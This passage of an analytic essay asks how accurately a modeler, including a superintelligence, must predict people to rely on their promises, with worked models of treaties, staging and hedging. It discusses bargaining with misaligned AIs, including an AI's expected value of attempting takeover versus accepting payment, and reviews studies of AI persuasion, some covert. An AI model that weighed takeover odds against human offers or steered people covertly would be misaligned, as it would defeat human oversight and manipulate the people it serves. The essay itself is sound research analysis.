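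A far more capable modeler might avoid this mistake, but it couldn't learn from a tournament of short-term questions whether it was making another one. A ten-year treaty is vulnerable to any large trend that everyone has misjudged, because the error has ten years to grow. In July 2026 Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. Their agreement is weak evidence, since both rely on similar language models and much the same public information. Alexander, who hopes for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably too different from those the systems had forecast well, but he admitted that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

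## How much accuracy a modeler needs before relying on people

Relying on a prediction means choosing a plan that does badly if the prediction fails. A state that scraps its missiles because it expects a rival to do the same is relying heavily on that prediction. A newspaper that gives a treaty a 70% chance of lasting isn't relying on its forecast, because it loses little if the treaty collapses.

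### The break-even probability

Suppose that, compared with the safest alternative, a plan gains *G* if people do as predicted and loses *L* if they don't. If the prediction has a probability *p* of being right, the plan's expected value is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive when

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

If the gain and the loss are equal, any probability above 50% is enough. If the loss is nine times the gain, the modeler needs more than 90%, and if it is 99 times the gain, more than 99%. These thresholds assume that only the average result matters, so a state that a single failure would destroy should want a wider margin.

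The professional forecasters on Metaculus had a Brier score of about 0.12. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get the same score by giving 86% to one side of every question. Relying on an 86% forecast is worthwhile only if the loss from being wrong is less than about six times the gain from being right. The professionals are much surer than that about some questions and much less sure about others, so their forecasts could support some high-stakes plans but not most.

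The modeler also has to know that its probability is right. When the loss is nine times the gain, a plan with a true 95% chance of success gains half of *G* on average, and a plan with a true 85% chance loses half of *G*. A track record would need about 300 independent 99% forecasts without a failure to show that such forecasts fail no more than 1% of the time, and no arms treaty has that many close parallels.

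### Twenty years at 95%

A country that has a 95% chance of keeping a promise each year, independently of other years, has about a 36% chance of keeping it for 20 years. It would need a 99.5% chance each year to have a 90% chance of keeping it for all 20.

The assumption that the years are independent matters a great deal. Suppose instead that 90% of countries would never break such a promise, and the other 10% have a 50% chance of breaking it in any given year. A country picked at random still has a 95% chance of complying in the first year, but its chance of complying for all 20 years is about 90%. Ten years of compliance would then be almost conclusive evidence that a country was reliable, whereas if every country had the same independent 5% risk each year, ten years of compliance would not change the forecast for the eleventh.

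A modeler that knows only the first-year failure rate can't tell these two worlds apart, although it could rely on a 20-year promise in only one of them. Greater ability might help most with tasks like sorting countries by reliability. Real treaties probably combine both patterns, since even a reliable country can elect a government that wants to leave.

### Getting by with less accuracy

A modeler needs much less foresight if it can watch what people do and change its plan. Suppose a state gains 1 point for each year that a rival complies with a treaty, and the rival has a 95% chance of complying each year until it first breaks the treaty. After that, the rival never complies again, and the state loses 5 points a year until it withdraws. Over 20 years, the state should expect to lose about 27 points if it can't withdraw, but to gain about 9 if it can withdraw within a year of the breach.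 The chance that the rival cheats at some point is 64% in both cases. Withdrawal helps only if the state notices the breach in time, so a secret laboratory that hides the breach could remove most of the benefit.

Hedging means giving something up in advance to make a failure less harmful. If a state would gain 10 from a kept treaty and lose 90 from a broken one, it must be more than 90% confident that its rival will comply. Suppose it could give up 2 to keep a few missiles in reserve, which would cut the loss from a breach to 10. It would then gain 8 or lose 12, so the threshold would fall to 60%. But the hedge may also make the rival less likely to comply, because the rival may interpret the reserve as a sign of distrust or as preparation for an attack.

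Some plans depend only on an average. A merchant with fifty contracts, each with a 70% chance of being honoured, might gain 1 from every honoured contract and lose 1 from every broken one. If the customers decide independently, the merchant has about a 0.1% chance of losing money overall. If recessions and other shared influences typically move every customer's chance by 10 percentage points, the chance of an overall loss rises to about 4%.

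An agreement can also proceed in stages. In the earlier treaty, the state gains 10 if its rival complies and loses 90 if it cheats. If 80% of rivals would comply throughout and 20% would cheat at the first opportunity, disarming all at once has an expected value of −10. If the two sides instead disarm in ten equal steps, and each stops as soon as the other cheats, the state loses only 9 when its rival cheats, and the expected value rises to 6.2. The required probability of compliance falls from 90% to 47%.

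A more patient cheat would comply for nine steps and break the tenth. The state would have gained 9 by then and would lose 9, for a net result of zero. The danger is greater if the last step is much larger than the others, or if earlier steps have left the state so weak that it could lose everything in one breach. Staging works poorly for any agreement that includes one large, irreversible act, such as giving up control of a powerful AI system.

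### Whether a superintelligence would believe human promises

Some writers hope that people could bargain with an AI whose goals conflict with theirs. For example, a government might promise the AI money or computing power if it helps people and doesn't try to seize control. The AI would then have to decide whether to rely on a promise that humans made collectively.

The best-known arguments against such bargains begin with the opposite problem, that humans can't predict the AI. *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an offer to make an AI smarter only if it will later treat humanity well. Humans can't tell an AI that will keep such a promise from one that won't, so they would treat both the same way. An AI with goals hostile to human interests would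 therefore gain nothing by keeping it.

A little algebra makes the condition exact. Let *B* be what the AI gains from human cooperation and *c* the cost of keeping its own side of the bargain. Let *k* be the chance that humans cooperate if the AI is going to keep its promise, and *b* the chance that they cooperate if it is going to break it. Keeping the promise is worth *k*(*B* − *c*) and breaking it is worth *bB*, so an AI that cares only about the payoff keeps its promise when

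*b*/*k* < 1 − *c*/*B*.

If the AI would have to give up half of what it gains to keep the promise, the condition holds only if humans are less than half as likely to cooperate with a traitor as with an honest partner. If humans can't tell the two apart, *b* equals *k* and the condition fails, however little the AI would have to give up. The AI may still be able to predict human behaviour perfectly then, but it would predict that humans will do the same thing whether or not it is honest.

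*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, tests the argument on a case in which both sides badly want a deal. A company has built one AI, and a reckless competitor is two months from building another that would kill everyone and destroy the first AI too. The page argues that the first AI would still have no reason to honour the deal after becoming a superintelligence. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, extends the point to groups of superintelligences. They might make agreements by examining one another's code, but humans would be left out because they can't reason reliably about such code.

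The argument is strong when humans have to do their part first and can't undo it, but weaker when they can check what they are getting before giving anything in return. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, an AI could sell evidence of its own misalignment (goals its developers didn't intend), and humans could verify some of that evidence immediately. They would not have to predict what the AI would do years later. A promise never to seize power is much harder to verify.

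Whether an AI would accept also depends on what it could get without a deal. Redwood Research thinks AIs strong enough to take over would probably refuse, but weaker ones might accept because they have no better option. Suppose control of the world is worth 1,000 to an AI, humans offer it 100, and it gets nothing if a takeover fails or humans break their promise. If its chance of taking over is 5%, the attempt is worth 50, so it should accept if it thinks humans are more than 50% likely to keep their promise. If its chance is 20%, the attempt is worth 200, and it should refuse even if it is certain humans would keep their promise.

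In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommends training AI systems to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work, and building institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them. Risk aversion changes which option the AI should prefer in the example. If it values each outcome at the square root of its size, a 20% chance of 1,000 is worth 6.3 and a certain 100 is worth 10, so it should prefer the deal if payment is certain. Human credibility still matters, because the AI should accept only if it thinks humans are more than about 63% likely to pay.

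### Why an AI might doubt the offer

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* explains why humans might have trouble reaching even 63%. The AI may not be sure the offer is real, since its developers can plant false beliefs in it through training or show it invented documents. The people making the offer may have no authority over the resources they promise, and nobody alive can bind future generations. An AI also has no legal right to own property. If its developers gave it the login details for a bank account with money in it, someone could take the money back unless the AI spent it at once, and other people would have less reason to object than if the owner were human.

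The essay treats these problems as easier to solve than earlier writers did. It argues that a generous offer can partly make up for low credibility. Under the break-even rule, if the AI thinks humans are only 20% likely to pay, a deal is worth accepting only if the promised gain is more than four times what the AI would lose by being cheated. But humans will pay only so much, and a very large promise is harder to believe. The essay therefore favors payments that arrive soon, that the AI can verify and that nobody can reverse. Like short stages, such payments reduce the need to predict people.

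Thompson (2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that a superintelligence might leave people with something even if it cared nothing for their welfare. Robbery yields only what people have already produced, so if they can withhold future output, the superintelligence may gain more by trading with them on credit. In other versions of the model, people can flee to rival superintelligences, which limits how much each can take, or a single ruler has a lasting interest in their output and so wants them to stay productive.

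Thompson's model requires much less accuracy from the modeler than a treaty does. The superintelligence needs to predict only that people will, on average, produce less if it takes everything they make. It doesn't have to know whether a particular government will honour a particular promise. But the argument depends on human output being worth something to the superintelligence. If machines could produce the same things more cheaply, a threat to stop working would not deter it.

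### Unpredictable people and predictable defectors

A superintelligence might refuse to rely on a human promise either because it can't tell whether people will keep it or because it can tell quite well that they won't. Discussions of human trustworthiness easily confuse these two reasons.

Suppose people keep 60% of promises of a certain kind. Each promise may have a 60% chance of being kept, with no available information that could improve on that estimate. Or 60% of the promises may be certain to hold and the rest certain to fail, and a good enough modeler can tell which are which. The overall record is the same in both cases. If the loss from a broken promise is nine times the gain from a kept one, the modeler should decline every deal in the first case, but in the second it should accept 60% of them and decline the rest. Better prediction would then help trustworthy people, because the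 modeler could distinguish them from the others.

To show that people are too unpredictable to trust, a researcher would need evidence that the best forecasts of whether people will keep similar promises stay well away from 0% and 100%, are well calibrated, and don't improve much with new kinds of information. Forecasting tournaments and the limits on predicting births provide this kind of evidence, though neither concerns promises to an AI. A long list of broken treaties would not be enough, since someone might have foreseen every breach.

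To show that people would predictably break their promises, a researcher would need cases where keeping a promise became burdensome, people broke it, and an informed observer had expected them to. Evidence about chaos, or about how poorly surveys predict school grades, has almost no bearing on this. A historian could start by examining how often states have kept promises to parties that, roughly like an AI today, had no army, no vote and no standing in court.

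Most of the barriers in the essay on trading with AIs are predictable. The people making an offer lack authority, those who come later will have different incentives, and the law gives the AI no remedy. An AI could foresee all of this without a detailed model of any human mind. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on human unpredictability either. The claim that a superintelligence would refuse human promises because elections are hard to forecast is a different argument and needs separate support.

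The remedies differ too. If a promise has a 60% chance of being kept, and the outcome depends on things nobody can foresee, the AI could accept a deal in which the gain from a kept promise is more than two thirds of the loss from a broken one, or the two sides could proceed in small steps. If everyone can see that the chance is 2%, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. It would make more sense to change what people will want to do when the time comes, for example by placing the payment with an independent foundation or passing a law that lets the AI sue.

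### Steering people instead of predicting them

A modeler that could control what people did would not need their promises. It might try to keep a society to an agreement by making frequent small corrections, most obviously by persuasion, as a controller can stabilize a chaotic system with small adjustments.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.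 When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

Most of the advantage seems to have come from speed. The AI wrote about 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. They found little sign that participants could tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive.

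Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A steerer that wanted people to keep a ten-year promise would have to continue persuading them.

The modeler would also have to get people's attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no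 question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Because a chatbot can't force its users into an open debate, Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterms had the same difficulty. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign whose chatbot texted voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and only 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If 15% did, and the conversation made each of them 21 points more likely to support the candidate, the campaign would have raised support among targeted voters by about 0.05 points.

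Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because polls often miss by that much for other reasons, and an error that large would hide a half-point effect from advertising. It does show that any effect of AI persuasion was small compared with the other factors that moved voters or distorted the polls.

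Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, estimates that AIs are somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and influencing whole populations. One example Linch cites suggests greater ability outside the laboratory. Researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds, and the accounts did better than about 98% of human users. But visitors to that forum, like participants in experiments, have chosen to listen. Today's systems are also a poor guide to what a far more capable one could do, especially if people consulted it every day and trusted its advice.

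### From opinions to outcomes

A persuader can change many people's minds and still be unable to determine what they decide together. In the earlier referendum example, an option expected to get 51% of the vote had only a 63% chance of winning, because shared events typically moved the vote by 3 points. To raise that chance to 95%, the persuader would need to lift the expected share to about 55%. If each conversation moved votes by 21 points, as much as it moved opinions, the persuader would have to hold an open conversation with almost a fifth of all voters, close enough to the vote that the effect hadn't faded.

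Opponents would also respond. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, and warned participants argued back more. A rival with its own persuasive AI could do more than issue warnings. If both sides can move opinion by about the same amount, their efforts may largely cancel out, leaving the result to depend on who reaches more voters and on events that neither side controls.

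Steering is most promising when very few people determine a decision. In the treaty vote that depended on one undecided senator, an open conversation that raised her chance of voting yes by 21 points would raise the chance of approval from 50% to 71%. One conversation could not have that much effect in a campaign among millions of voters. But 71% is still far below the 90% that a modeler needs when the loss from failure is nine times the gain from success. Even if the treaty were approved, keeping it would depend on later governments, whose members the modeler would also have to identify and persuade while others tried to persuade them of the opposite.
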